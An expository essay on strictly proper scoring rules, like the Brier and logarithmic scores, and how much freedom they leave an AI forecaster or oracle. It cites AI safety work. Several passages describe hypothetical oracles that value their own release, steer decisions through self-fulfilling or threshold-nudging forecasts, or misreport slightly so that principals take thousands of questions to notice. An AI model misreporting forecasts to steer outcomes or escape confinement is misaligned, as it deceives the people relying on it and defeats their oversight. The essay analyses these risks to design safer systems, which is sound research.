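# Strictly proper scoring rules and the freedom they leave an AI forecaster

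## Why it matters whether a forecasting AI can choose its answer

A scoring rule is a formula that gives a probability forecast a number based on what then happened. A weather service that forecasts a 70% chance of rain receives one number if it rains and another if it stays dry. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get the highest expected score only by reporting the probability they actually believe. People have used such rules to get honest probabilities from human experts. Some researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep capable AI systems from doing harm, want to apply them, or training methods with the same property, to AI systems that only state probabilities. These researchers want there to be a single best answer so that the AI can't choose among several acceptable ones according to which effects on its readers it prefers.

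### An AI that only answers

Researchers have long called such a system an oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defined an Oracle AI as one whose only action in the world is to answer questions. The answers could take any form, but here they are probabilities.

The case for building a forecasting AI starts from a view of what makes an AI dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs three things at once: affordances (the range of actions open to it), goal-directedness (preferences about how the world turns out) and intelligence. The paper claims that removing any one of them would remove most of the risk of losing control over the system. It proposes a system called the Scientist AI, which keeps the intelligence but is designed to have no goals and to do nothing except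 compute the probability of an answer to a question.

A machine could be very intelligent and have no preferences. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. A classifier rewarded only for probabilities that fit the data has no preference between the categories, but it gains one if its designers count errors in one category double. Whether a predictor has preferences therefore depends on how people train it, and a training detail that nobody thought of as a goal can introduce a preference.

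Yudkowsky (2008) objected to the idea early, arguing in *Dreams of Friendliness* that an AI cannot answer hard questions without goals of some kind, because it has to pick each answer from all possible responses and needs something to aim at. This seems right, but a system can aim at the correct probability without aiming at any state of the world, and a defender of oracles needs only that distinction. The distinction holds up as long as there is a single correct probability, but if several answers qualify as correct, something other than correctness has to decide between them.

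It matters what determines a forecasting AI's answer because people act on answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) observed that even a perfectly confined oracle, whose only channel to the outside is its replies, can affect the world through them. They deliberately assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, values its own release above everything else, and has at least one possible answer that would eventually lead its keepers to release it. Such an oracle gives that answer whatever the question. Nobody knows whether real systems will resemble this one, and Armstrong and O'Rourke do not claim that they will. They reason that a design that is safe under these assumptions is also safe under milder ones.

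However, a forecast can influence the outcome even when the AI isn't scheming. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives a more ordinary example, in which a user asks an oracle for a stock's price in one week's time in order to trade on the answer. Anyone who learns the answer takes it into account when trading, and the trades move the price. The forecast may therefore turn out right or wrong only because people read it.

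### Belief, report and score

Consider the yes-or-no question of whether a river will flood a certain district before the end of June. The forecaster is the person or AI system that states a probability. The principal is whoever asks for the forecast, awards the score and acts on the answer. The forecaster's belief, *p*, is the probability it assigns to the flood, and its report, *r*, is the probability it states. The forecaster is honest, in the narrow sense used here, when *r* equals *p*.

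At the end of June, somebody settles the question by officially determining which outcome occurred. The forecaster then receives a score, a number that depends on its report and the outcome, with higher numbers being better. Settling a question can be hard. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking an oracle whether a medical treatment will work yields useful information only if somebody actually tests the treatment whenever the answer counts towards the oracle's reward.

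The forecaster has to choose its report before it knows the outcome, so it can aim only at its expected score. This is the average of the possible scores, each weighted by the probability the forecaster gives to that outcome. Suppose *p* is 0.7, and a report would earn 9 points if the flood comes and 2 points if it does not. Its expected score is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2, or 6.9 points.

The expected score of 6.9 is calculated from the forecaster's own probabilities. If the forecaster has misjudged the river and the true chance of a flood is 0.4, the same report will earn 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.8 points on average over many such cases. But the forecaster does not know this, so it chooses its report based on the 6.9. Although the score compares the report with the outcome, the incentive to choose one report over another depends on what the forecaster believes. Strict propriety makes honesty the best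 policy for a forecaster that wants a high score, but it does not make the forecaster's belief true. An AI with a poor model of rivers could report its belief exactly and still mislead everyone who relied on it.

### A ministry that accepts any answer within ten points

A hypothetical case shows what an AI could do with a range of acceptable answers. A ministry asks an AI system for the probability of a flood and will put up a temporary barrier if the answer exceeds 50%. Inspectors accept any answer within ten percentage points of the true probability. The true probability is 46%, and the AI knows it.

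The inspectors accept any report from 36% to 56%. The district gets no barrier if the AI reports 46%, but it gets one if the AI reports 52%. An AI that cares whether the barrier goes up can therefore decide that itself without giving an answer that anyone would reject.

The AI has this power whenever the true probability is above 40% and no higher than 60%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, that is one question in five. The inspectors could tighten their tolerance to one point, which would narrow the band to between 49% and 51% and leave the AI with this power on one question in fifty. However, any tolerance above zero leaves the AI some freedom.

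The AI has this power only when the decision is close, so a single nudge does little harm if the threshold reflects everything the ministry cares about. Suppose the barrier costs 5 million euros and would prevent 10 million euros of damage if the flood came, which is why the ministry set its threshold at 50%. At a true probability of 46%, the barrier prevents 4.6 million euros of damage on average, so the AI's nudge costs the ministry 0.4 million. No nudge in the band costs more than about 1 million. But thresholds are often round numbers picked for convenience, and the AI may care about a consequence of the barrier that the ministry didn't count when it set the threshold. Losses can also add up when a system answers thousands of questions and leans the same way in every close case.

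The example is close to a use that Bengio and colleagues propose for the Scientist AI, as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that an action proposed by another AI causes harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the estimate crossed a threshold. Whoever can shift that estimate by a few percentage points can therefore determine which borderline actions go ahead.

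The case is unrealistic in one respect, since it gives the ministry inspectors who know the true probability. A principal with such inspectors would not need a forecaster. Real principals usually learn only whether the flood came, and a single flood or dry spring is compatible with almost any forecast.

### One valid answer for each question

Several answers can also pass a check that allows no error. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer, and the money and effort that go into the company depend on it. In his example, announcing 0.1 makes 0.1 the correct probability, announcing 0.9 makes 0.9 correct, and announcing 0.8 makes 0.8 correct, though precariously. The question gives no reason to prefer one of these answers, but the founder's prospects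 depend on which one the oracle announces.

Heitzig objects to the oracle choosing its answer, not to its influence. People consult a forecaster because they want the answer to guide what they do. Any rule by which the system picks among several valid answers gives it discretion, meaning the freedom to choose among reports that score the same or nearly the same. A capable system could in principle use that discretion to steer towards outcomes it likes, such as a world that is easier to predict. The ministry's AI has discretion because of the ten-point tolerance, and the founder's oracle has it because its forecasts are self-fulfilling.

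Bengio and colleagues had already required that their Scientist AI produce only one valid probability for each query. They concede that an oracle's answers inform its users' decisions, so even a system that only answers questions can affect the world indirectly. If each question has only one valid probability, the question and the evidence fix the answer, and the system cannot substitute another whose effects it prefers. If several probabilities are valid, the training objective (the quantity that training pushes the system to optimise) penalises none of them, so training does not stop the system from choosing among them by their effects. The system would then have what they call "degrees of freedom" to influence the world, and it could use them to steer events, for instance through self-fulfilling prophecies.

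The multiple solutions of concern in this passage arise from questions that suppose an event of probability zero, for which any number satisfies the objective. The paper therefore proposes keeping inconsistent questions away from the system. It describes the resulting unique solution as something that "reduces the chance" of unintended agentic behaviour, but does not claim that it eliminates that chance.

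The argument does not assume that the designers have built a system with goals. Bengio and colleagues use the term "hidden agentic processes" for anything inside the predictor that pursues an end nobody gave it. They think such processes are unlikely to arise in their design, partly because it favours short theories of the world. If a theory needed ten extra bits of instructions for pursuing some goal, it would be 1,024 times less probable before any data came in. But they treat the question as open, and requiring a single answer provides a second safeguard in case the predictor does have preferences. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) has since argued the wider case for such a predictor formally, although LawZero, the organisation building the Scientist AI, stresses that the argument rests on assumptions.

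Some researchers accept that a question may have several valid answers, as long as the system has no say in which one it gives. In a note in *The Scientist AI*, an overview of the project, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues suggest that where several predictions fit the world, one can choose between them without regard to the consequences, for example by taking the prediction that makes the weakest commitments about the future. Heitzig similarly lays down a rule in advance that fixes the oracle's answer. These proposals do not really conflict with the demand for uniqueness, because the question and the rule together determine one answer, and all of these researchers reject letting the system break a tie for itself.

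A harder problem is that the unique best answer exists in theory, while the principal deals with a trained system. Bengio and colleagues say that their network will only approximate the optimum, and they expect the approximation to improve with more computing power. Suppose it comes within ten points. The Scientist AI's reports would then fall in the same range as those of the ministry's AI. The two situations would still differ, because an approximation error need not favour any outcome and the training objective penalises it, though perhaps only slightly. But a hidden preference could shift the reports within that margin, and a user who saw only the reports would have trouble telling a preference from a mistake.

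Bengio and colleagues derive their single answer from a training objective that compares the network's probabilities with those implied by the system's own theories of the world. Strictly proper scoring aims at a single answer more directly, and it has been part of the discussion of oracles since at least Armstrong and O'Rourke, who proposed rewarding their oracle with a proper scoring rule. Once the outcome is known, the principal scores the report against it. This requires no inspectors who know the true probability, and it does not treat a range of reports as equally acceptable. If the AI that advises the ministry believes the probability is 46% and wants the highest expected score, reporting 46% is better than reporting 52% or any other number. How much of the forecaster's freedom to choose does this remove?

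## How a strictly proper score makes one report the best

A strictly proper score leaves no freedom to a forecaster that cares only about its score, because each belief has exactly one best report. Working through the short proof shows which conditions this guarantee needs.

### Proper and strictly proper

For a yes-or-no question, write S(r, 1) for the score that a report *r* earns if the event happens, and S(r, 0) for the score it earns if the event does not. With belief *p*, the forecaster's expected score is then

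p × S(r, 1) + (1 − p) × S(r, 0).

The rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, *r* = *p*. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Each condition must hold for every belief, since the principal does not know in advance what the forecaster will believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines both terms for any set of outcomes, so they also apply to forecasts that spread probability over five election candidates or all possible heights of a river.

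The safety argument requires a strictly proper score. If a principal awards 7 points whatever the forecaster reports, the score is proper because no lie does better than honesty, but it is not strictly proper because every lie does equally well. Gneiting and Raftery give a less trivial example, the zero-one score, which is also proper but not strictly proper. On a yes-or-no question, it awards one point if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs, and zero otherwise. A forecaster that believes a flood has a 70% chance expects 0.7 points from any report above 50%, so it has no incentive to report 70% rather than 51% or 99%.

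A principal can multiply all of a strictly proper rule's scores by the same positive number, or add an amount that depends only on the outcome, without changing which report is best. Other adjustments can change it. For example, meteorologists often compute a skill score, which divides a forecaster's improvement over a baseline forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have achieved. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. This is because the divisor depends on the outcome and so gives some outcomes more weight than others.

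### The Brier score

The Brier penalty is the squared gap between the report and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and as 0 if it did not. A forecaster that reports *r* pays (1 − r)² if the flood comes and r² if the district stays dry. Its Brier score is the negative of this penalty, so the lowest penalty is the highest score. The expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

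Multiplying this out gives p − 2pr + r², and adding and subtracting p² turns it into

p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term depends only on the belief, so the report does not affect it. The second term is a square, which is zero when *r* equals *p* and positive otherwise. Whatever the forecaster believes, reporting that belief is therefore the only way to minimize the expected score.

Suppose *p* is 0.7. An honest forecaster reports 0.7 and expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. If it reports 0.8 it expects 0.22, and if it reports 1 it expects 0.30. Exaggerating by ten points adds only 0.01 to the expected penalty, and how much protection so small an increase gives is a separate question, but any report other than 0.7 adds something.

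Squaring works because each further step away from the outcome adds more to the penalty than the last. If the forecaster raises its report r from zero in small steps, each step lowers the penalty for the case where the flood comes, at a rate of 2(1 − r), and raises the penalty for the case where it does not, at a rate of 2r. If the forecaster believes the flood has probability p, its expected gain from another step is proportional to p − r. Raising the report therefore improves its expected score until r reaches p, and worsens it after that.

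The same arithmetic works on frequencies. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, scored ten actual forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. He added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice the ones used here. With his figures halved, a forecaster who stated 30% every time would have had an average penalty of 0.21, which is 0.3 × 0.7. One who stated 20% every time would have had 0.22, and the extra 0.01 is the square of the ten-point gap. The actual forecasts did much better, at 0.095, because they gave rain a higher probability on some occasions than on others.

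For a numerical quantity, such as the river's peak height, statisticians use an extension of the Brier score called the continuous ranked probability score. It applies the Brier penalty to the forecast probability that the river will stay below each possible height, then adds up the results.

### Why absolute error fails

Many people would find it more natural to penalize the forecaster by the distance between its report and the outcome, which seems fair because larger misses get larger penalties. A report of 0.7 would then get a penalty of 0.3 if the flood came and 0.7 if it did not.

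The expected penalty is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r. With *p* at 0.7 this equals 0.7 − 0.4r, which keeps falling as the report rises. An honest report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42 and a report of 1 has one of 0.30, so the forecaster does best by claiming that the flood is certain. Raising the report by 0.1 lowers the penalty by 0.1 if the flood comes and adds 0.1 if it does not, whatever the report was before. Since the flood is more likely than not, every increase lowers the expected penalty.

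A forecaster that maximises this score reports 1 when its belief is above 50% and 0 when it is below. The ministry in the earlier example would learn only which side of 50% the AI's belief was on. If the belief is exactly 50%, every report has the same expected score, so the forecaster may report anything.

Gneiting and Raftery discuss the equivalent reward, which they call the linear score: the forecaster receives the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. They note that this score is not proper "despite its intuitive appeal". They find a similar fault in a criterion that statisticians have used to choose between models of numerical data. It penalizes a forecast by the squared distance between the predicted average and the observed value, plus the forecast's variance, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. The variance penalty is presumably there to discourage vagueness,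 but it means that a forecaster does best by stating a single value with certainty, however unsure it is, because the variance is then zero.

### The logarithmic and spherical scores

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. If the forecaster reports a probability r of a flood, it scores ln(r) if the flood comes and ln(1 − r) if it does not. The best possible score is 0, for a forecaster that was certain and right. There is no lower limit, and the lowest scores go to forecasters that called the actual outcome practically impossible. A forecaster that gave that outcome a probability of one in a hundred scores −4.6, one in a million scores −13.8, and zero scores minus infinity.

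The logarithmic score is also used to train the AI systems that most people use. In pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, a language model learns by giving a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the loss that this training minimises, the cross-entropy, is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. This does not establish whether a system trained this way reports what it believes.

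The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by a measure of the whole report's size:

r / √(r² + (1 − r)²) if the event happens, and (1 − r) / √(r² + (1 − r)²) if it does not.

The spherical score is named for its geometry. If we draw the report as an arrow from the origin to the point (*r*, 1 − *r*) and rescale it to length one, its tip lies on a circle, or on a sphere when there are three outcomes. The expected score measures how far this arrow reaches in the direction of the belief, the arrow to (*p*, 1 − *p*). It is greatest when the two arrows point the same way, which happens only if *r* equals *p*. Spherical scores run from 0 to 1, so even a forecaster that is certain and wrong loses a limited amount.

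For a forecaster with a belief of 0.7, the expected scores compare as follows.

| Score (higher is better) | Reports 0.7 | Reports 0.8 | Reports 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.21 | −0.22 | −0.30 |
| Logarithmic score | −0.611 | −0.639 | minus infinity |
| Spherical score | 0.762 | 0.752 | 0.700 |
| Absolute error, with sign reversed | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.30 |

All three strictly proper rules give an honest report the best expected score, but they differ in where on the probability scale a dishonest report loses the most. One forecaster might believe 50% and report 60%, while another believes 89% and reports 99%. Both lose 0.01 on average under the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, the first loses about 0.020 and the second 0.169, more than eight times as much. Under the spherical score, the first loses more, 0.014 against 0.006. A principal that mainly fears false certainty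 therefore has a reason to choose the logarithmic score, while one that acts on probabilities near 50% might prefer the spherical score.

### A curve and its tangent lines

There are infinitely many strictly proper scores, and they can all be pictured the same way. Under the Brier score, for example, a report of 0.8 gets −0.04 if the flood comes and −0.64 if it does not. A forecaster that is sure of a flood therefore expects −0.04 from this report, and one that is sure of no flood expects −0.64. For beliefs in between, the expected score lies on the straight line that joins these two values. Every report has such a line, and a forecaster with belief *p* gets the best expected score by choosing the report whose line is highest at *p*.

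The highest points that any line reaches at each belief form a curve, G(p), which gives the best expected score that a forecaster with that belief can attain. For the Brier score, G(p) is −p(1 − p), which is 0 at both ends and falls to −0.25 at p = 0.5. Such a curve is always convex, meaning that it never bends downwards, because it follows the highest of a set of straight lines. If the rule is strictly proper, the line for the report 0.8 is the tangent to the curve at the belief 0.8 and lies below the curve everywhere else.

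One can also start from the curve. Draw any strictly convex curve over the beliefs from 0 to 1. For each report *r*, draw the tangent at *r* and read off its height at the two ends:

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) and S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r),

where G′(r) is the slope of the curve at *r*. (At a corner, any line that touches the curve there without crossing it will do.) The result is a strictly proper score. Gneiting and Raftery prove that apart from some badly behaved cases every strictly proper score arises in this way, and they call the result the Savage representation, after the statistician Leonard Savage. For the Brier score at 0.7, the curve has height −0.21 and slope 0.4. The tangent ends at −0.21 + 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.09 on one side and at −0.21 − 0.7 × 0.4 = −0.49 on the other. These are the Brier scores of a 70% forecast when the flood comes and when it does not.

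The picture shows where a score leaves the forecaster discretion. The curve of the zero-one score is a V made of two straight pieces. All the tangents along a straight piece are the same line, so all the reports there score the same. With absolute error, the lines all cross at the belief 0.5, and only the lines for the reports 0 and 1 are ever higher than all the others.

It also gives the cost of a misreport. A forecaster with belief *p* that reports *r* has chosen the tangent at *r*, which at *p* runs below the curve. What it gives up is the gap between the two:

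G(p) − G(r) − G′(r)(p − r).

Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence. With a belief of 0.7 and a report of 0.8, the curve stands at −0.21 and the tangent at −0.22, and the gap is the 0.01 found earlier. For the Brier score the formula reduces to (r − p)². For the logarithmic score it becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

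p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

Under the logarithmic score, the expected loss from misreporting is asymmetric. A forecaster that believes 89% and reports 99% loses 0.169 on average, but one that believes 99% and reports 89% loses only 0.081. Savage showed that for yes-or-no questions, if swapping the belief and the report always leaves the expected loss unchanged, that loss must be a multiple of the squared gap between them. So the Brier score and its rescalings are the only strictly proper scores for such questions that penalize overstatement and understatement equally.

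Under any strictly proper score that treats "yes" and "no" symmetrically, an honest forecaster expects a higher score when its belief is more extreme. With the Brier score, it expects −0.25 at a belief of 50%, −0.21 at 70% and −0.09 at 90%. This gives the forecaster a reason to learn more. Suppose it believes 70% but could first read a river gauge, which would move its belief to 90% or to 50% with equal chance. Its expected score after reading is the average of −0.09 and −0.25, or −0.17, which is higher than the −0.21 it expects without the gauge. The forecaster also has a reason to prefer events that are easier to predict, which matters if it can pick its questions or affect the answers.

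We can also use bets instead of tangents to see why lying never improves the expected score. Suppose the principal offers a series of bets on the flood, one for each probability *t* from 0 to 1. The bet at *t* pays 1 − t if the flood comes and costs *t* if it does not, so a forecaster with belief *p* expects to make p − t on it. The principal enters the forecaster into every bet whose *t* is below its report. If the report is honest, the forecaster gets every bet with a positive expected return and no others. An AI that believes the chance of a flood is 46% but reports 52% also gets the bets between those two numbers, and it expects to lose on each of them. If the stakes are equal at every *t*, the total payoff is half the Brier score plus an amount that does not depend on the report.

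This illustrates a theorem that Gneiting and Raftery credit to the statistician Mark Schervish. Under mild conditions, a score for yes-or-no questions is proper if it spreads some weight over the possible thresholds, and strictly proper if every interval of thresholds, however short, gets some. If an interval gets no weight, a forecaster whose belief lies inside it can report any other number in it without worsening its expected score.

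### Where the rules came from

The idea began with weather forecasters gaming their own evaluations. Brier, who worked at the United States Weather Bureau, complained that verification systems could tempt a forecaster into "hedging" or "playing the system". He wrote that it was often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to analyse the weather. He wanted a scheme that would not influence forecasters in any undesirable way, and thought that stating forecasts as probabilities made one possible. He thought a little experience with his score would convince forecasters that they could not beat it by forecasting only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them. He showed by calculation that the best constant forecast is the observed frequency, but asserted the more general point about honest reporting without a formal proof.

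Two years later the statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score. In 1956 the computer scientist John McCarthy went beyond particular formulas and characterised the proper scores for any finite number of outcomes, in a short paper called "Measures of the Value of Information". In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem as finding a rule for paying a weatherman, based on his stated probabilities and the weather that followed, that would make him state the probabilities he actually held. McCarthy also wanted the weatherman to carry out the experiments his client would have chosen to pay for, which is a more general form of the river-gauge problem. His solution amounted to selling the weatherman the client's business and adding a fair side bet on the weather. He admitted in the letter that the paper contained an error in the case of only two possible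 weathers, but he had lost interest by the time he heard of it and never understood exactly what was wrong.

Savage (1971) described how to use such payments to draw out a person's subjective probabilities. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, used the mathematics of convex functions to extend McCarthy's result to forecasts of continuous quantities. Gneiting and Raftery's theorem covers both cases and more general ones. The subject is older than most AI research, and its founders had in mind human experts paid by clients who could check the weather the next day.

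### What the guarantee assumes

The derivations above rely on five assumptions.

1. The principal fixes the question and the outcome space before the forecaster reports. The expected score is an average over a given list of outcomes, and the proof compares reports on that list only. It does not compare one question or list with another.
2. Every part of the report enters the score. A strictly proper score singles out the best value of *r*. If the forecaster adds a paragraph of explanation that nobody scores, the proof has no bearing on that paragraph.
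3. Somebody observes the outcome and settles the question, whatever the forecaster reported. Both S(r, 1) and S(r, 0) have to be amounts that the forecaster will really receive.
4. The forecaster maximises its expected score and nothing else. This excludes an outside interest in what the principal does. It also excludes a forecaster that wants only to finish first in a contest, since such a forecaster may prefer a gamble to a higher average.
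5. The report does not affect the outcome.

The last assumption is that the report does not affect the chance of a flood. It is easy to miss because it is only implicit in the proof for the Brier score, which held *p* constant while varying *r*. McCarthy made it explicit. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote his paper as stipulating that neither the forecaster nor its client can influence the predicted event, and they observe that most later work on scoring rules assumes at least that the forecast has no such influence. This was plainly true for a weatherman in 1956, but the startup founder's chance of success changes with the report, because her investors read the oracle's answer. The calculation that singled out *r* = *p* relied on a fixed *p*, and in her case *p* is not fixed.

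## How little a small misreport costs

A strictly proper score gives the honest report the best expected score, but nearby reports score almost as well. If the ministry's AI believes the chance of a flood is 46% but reports 51%, which is enough to get the barrier built, its expected Brier penalty rises only from 0.2484 to 0.2509, about 1%.

### The cost grows with the square of the error

A forecaster that believes an event is 70% likely but reports 75% adds 0.0025 to its expected Brier penalty of 0.21. Reporting 71% instead makes the error a fifth as large and adds only 0.0001, a twenty-fifth as much.

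A forecaster loses so little from a small error because, in the series of bets from the previous section, the losing bets just above its belief are almost fair. If it doubles an overstatement, it takes twice as many losing bets and loses twice as much on each, on average, so its total loss is four times as large.

The same holds for every strictly proper score whose curve G is smooth. Near the belief, the cost of a misreport is approximately

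½ G″(p)(r − p)²,

where G″(p) is the curvature, the rate at which the slope of the curve changes at *p*. The Brier score has a curvature of 2 everywhere, which gives (r − p)². The logarithmic score has a curvature of 1/(p(1 − p)), so its cost is about (r − p)² / (2p(1 − p)). For a move from 70% to 75% this comes to 0.0060, and the exact figure is 0.0064, on an expected score of −0.611. That is again about 1%.

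Some strictly proper scores are even flatter. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) point out in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that the curvature of such a score can be zero at isolated reports. For example, the curve 2(p − ½)⁴ gives a strictly proper score with the same range as the Brier score. A forecaster that believes 50% and reports 60% loses 0.01 under the Brier score but only 0.0006 under this one.

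### How many questions it takes to notice

Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that each of many independent events has a 70% chance of happening but reports 75% every time, and the principal knows the honest forecast and can compare the two forecasts' penalties. The penalty for reporting 75% is 0.0275 lower than the honest penalty when the event happens and 0.0725 higher when it doesn't. On average, the honest penalty is lower by 0.0025, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.046, about eighteen times as much.

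In general, this standard deviation is 2|r − p|√(p(1 − p)). Averaging over *n* questions divides it by √n, which gives the standard error, the typical amount by which chance shifts the average. Statisticians commonly treat a difference of two standard errors as evidence of a real effect. The expected difference in penalty reaches that size when

n = 16p(1 − p) / (r − p)²,

which is about 1,340 questions in this case. Even with that many questions, chance leaves the observed difference below two standard errors half the time. To have an 80% chance of passing the mark, the principal needs about 2,700. A forecaster that answers one question a day takes more than three and a half years to answer the first 1,340.

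The table gives the cost of several misreports by a forecaster that believes 70%.

| Report | Added Brier penalty | Loss under the logarithmic score | Questions until the expected Brier difference reaches two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 33,600 |
| 72% | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | 8,400 |
| 75% | 0.0025 | 0.0064 | 1,344 |
| 80% | 0.0100 | 0.0282 | 336 |

Raising the stakes can make honesty more attractive to a forecaster that has something else to gain from misreporting, but it does not make the misreport easier to detect. If the principal pays 1,000 euros per point of Brier score, the misreport of 75% costs the forecaster 2.50 euros per question on average, and the standard deviation of the difference is 46 euros. If the principal pays a million euros per point, both numbers are a thousand times larger, and it still takes 1,340 questions to tell the misreport from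 an honest report.

Choosing another smooth score hardly helps either. For small misreports, the average difference and its standard deviation are both proportional to the curvature at the belief, so the curvature cancels out. Calculated exactly, the figure for the logarithmic score is about 1,300 questions.

A principal can catch this forecaster sooner by ignoring the scores and counting events. If events that the forecaster puts at 75% happen 70% of the time, the gap reaches two standard errors after about 340 questions. However, this works only if the forecaster errs in the same direction whenever it says 75%. If it believes 70% on half of those questions and 80% on the other half, the events will happen 75% of the time and the forecaster will look perfectly calibrated. Comparing penalties would still expose it eventually, but only because the principal in this example knows the honest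 forecast for each question, which real principals do not.

### Rounded reports

Many principals ask for round numbers. Suppose the forecaster may report only multiples of ten percentage points. Under the Brier score (lower is better), its best report is the permitted value nearest to its belief, so it reports 70% for every belief between 65% and 75%. If its belief is exactly 65%, reporting either 60% or 70% raises its expected Brier score by 0.0025 compared with reporting 65%, so the score gives it no reason to prefer one over the other.

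With eleven permitted reports, the picture of tangent lines has only eleven lines. Each line crosses its neighbour at the belief where the two reports have the same expected score. Under the Brier score, these crossings lie exactly halfway between permitted values. The logarithmic score shifts them because it penalises false certainty more heavily. Its crossing between 60% and 70% is at a belief of 65.1%, and its crossing between 80% and 90% is at 85.5%. Under the logarithmic score, a report of 100% is better than one of 90% only if the forecaster is certain.

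An exact tie is rare if beliefs can take any value, but near a tie the forecaster can move its report by ten points and barely worsen its expected score. Suppose the ministry adopts this rounding and the AI believes that the chance of a flood is 54%. Its best permitted report is 50%, which leaves the district without a barrier. Reporting 60% instead gets the barrier built and worsens the AI's expected score by only 0.002. Without rounding, a report ten points away from the best one would worsen it by 0.01. A finer scale mostly removes the problem. If the ministry accepts whole percentages, the AI can always report within half a point of its belief, and at a tie it chooses between two reports only one point apart.

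### Steeper in one place, flatter in another

The principal could instead design a score with more curvature where misreports do the most harm. But if the score has to stay within a fixed range, its average curvature over the whole probability scale is limited. For scores between 0 and 1 the limit is 2, and a Brier score moved into that range already reaches it, so raising the curvature above 2 in one region requires lowering it below 2 in another.

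Since the ministry acts on a threshold of 50%, it might want a curvature of 11 between 45% and 55% and of 1 everywhere else, which keeps the average at 2. Moving a report from 46% to 51% then worsens the expected score by 0.0138, more than five times as much as under the Brier score, while moving one from 70% to 75% worsens it by 0.00125, half as much as under the Brier score. This suits the ministry as long as nobody else uses the same forecasts with a different threshold.

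Economists and computer scientists who study this choice have mostly wanted to reward effort. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) consider a forecaster that can either report its initial belief or first do one fixed piece of work to improve it. They look for the scoring rule, with scores between 0 and 1, that maximises the expected gain from doing the work. For a yes-or-no question, the best curve is a V with its corner at the initial belief, so all its curvature is at that point.

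The forecaster in the previous section starts at 70% and can read a river gauge. The reading is worth 0.04 under the Brier score and 0.143 under the V-shaped score. But a principal who uses the V-shaped score gives the forecaster almost no incentive to report an exact probability, because the score depends only on whether the report is above or below 70%. Reports of 71% and 99% get the same score.

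Li and colleagues treat the loss of strict propriety as unimportant, because mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper score restores it. This is reasonable for their purpose. But under a mixture of 99% V-shaped score and 1% Brier score, which is strictly proper, a forecaster that believes 80% and reports 85% loses only 0.000025 in expectation. This rule would satisfy a safety argument that requires only strict propriety, although it leaves the forecaster almost indifferent among all the reports on one side of 70%. Lovén and Tarkoma note that collapsing the curvature in this way is optimal only when the score is the principal's sole instrument, since curvature penalizes a forecaster for pretending to hold a different belief.

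The V-shaped score also requires the principal to know the forecaster's initial belief. Li and colleagues show that the Brier score performs fairly well without that knowledge. If the best possible score would make the work worth *c*, the Brier score makes it worth at least *c*². No other score fixed in advance for all initial beliefs can guarantee more than 32 times that amount.

In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020) let the forecaster choose how much effort to put in. A coin has an unknown bias, with all values equally likely. The forecaster may flip it as often as it wants, at a fixed cost per flip, and then reports the probability that the coin will land heads tomorrow. They compare scores that pay a perfectly informed forecaster the same amount on average, and look for the one that leaves the smallest average error when flips are cheap.

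Precision is expensive because the expected score is nearly flat around the truth. After *n* flips, the error is typically proportional to 1/√n. The score penalises the square of the error, so the expected gain from one more flip is proportional to 1/n². The forecaster stops once this gain is smaller than the cost of a flip, which leaves an error proportional to the fourth root of that cost. To halve the error, a principal has to pay sixteen times as much.

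The choice of score matters less than the size of the payment. According to Neyman and colleagues' index, the logarithmic score leaves an average error about 3% above the lowest achievable, the Brier score about 10% and the spherical score about 17%. The score with the lowest average error is strictly proper, and it rewards precision mainly near 0 and 100%, and less near 50%. If the principal cares most about avoiding large errors, the best score is instead steeper around 50% and so flat near 0 and 100% that a forecaster gains little by distinguishing a 98% chance from a 99% one.

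### What people did when they knew the incentives

Economists have tested whether people report honestly under such flat incentives. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability that a red urn had been selected rather than a blue one, for example 80%, and then asked them to report how likely the red urn was, so the experimenters knew what an honest report would be.

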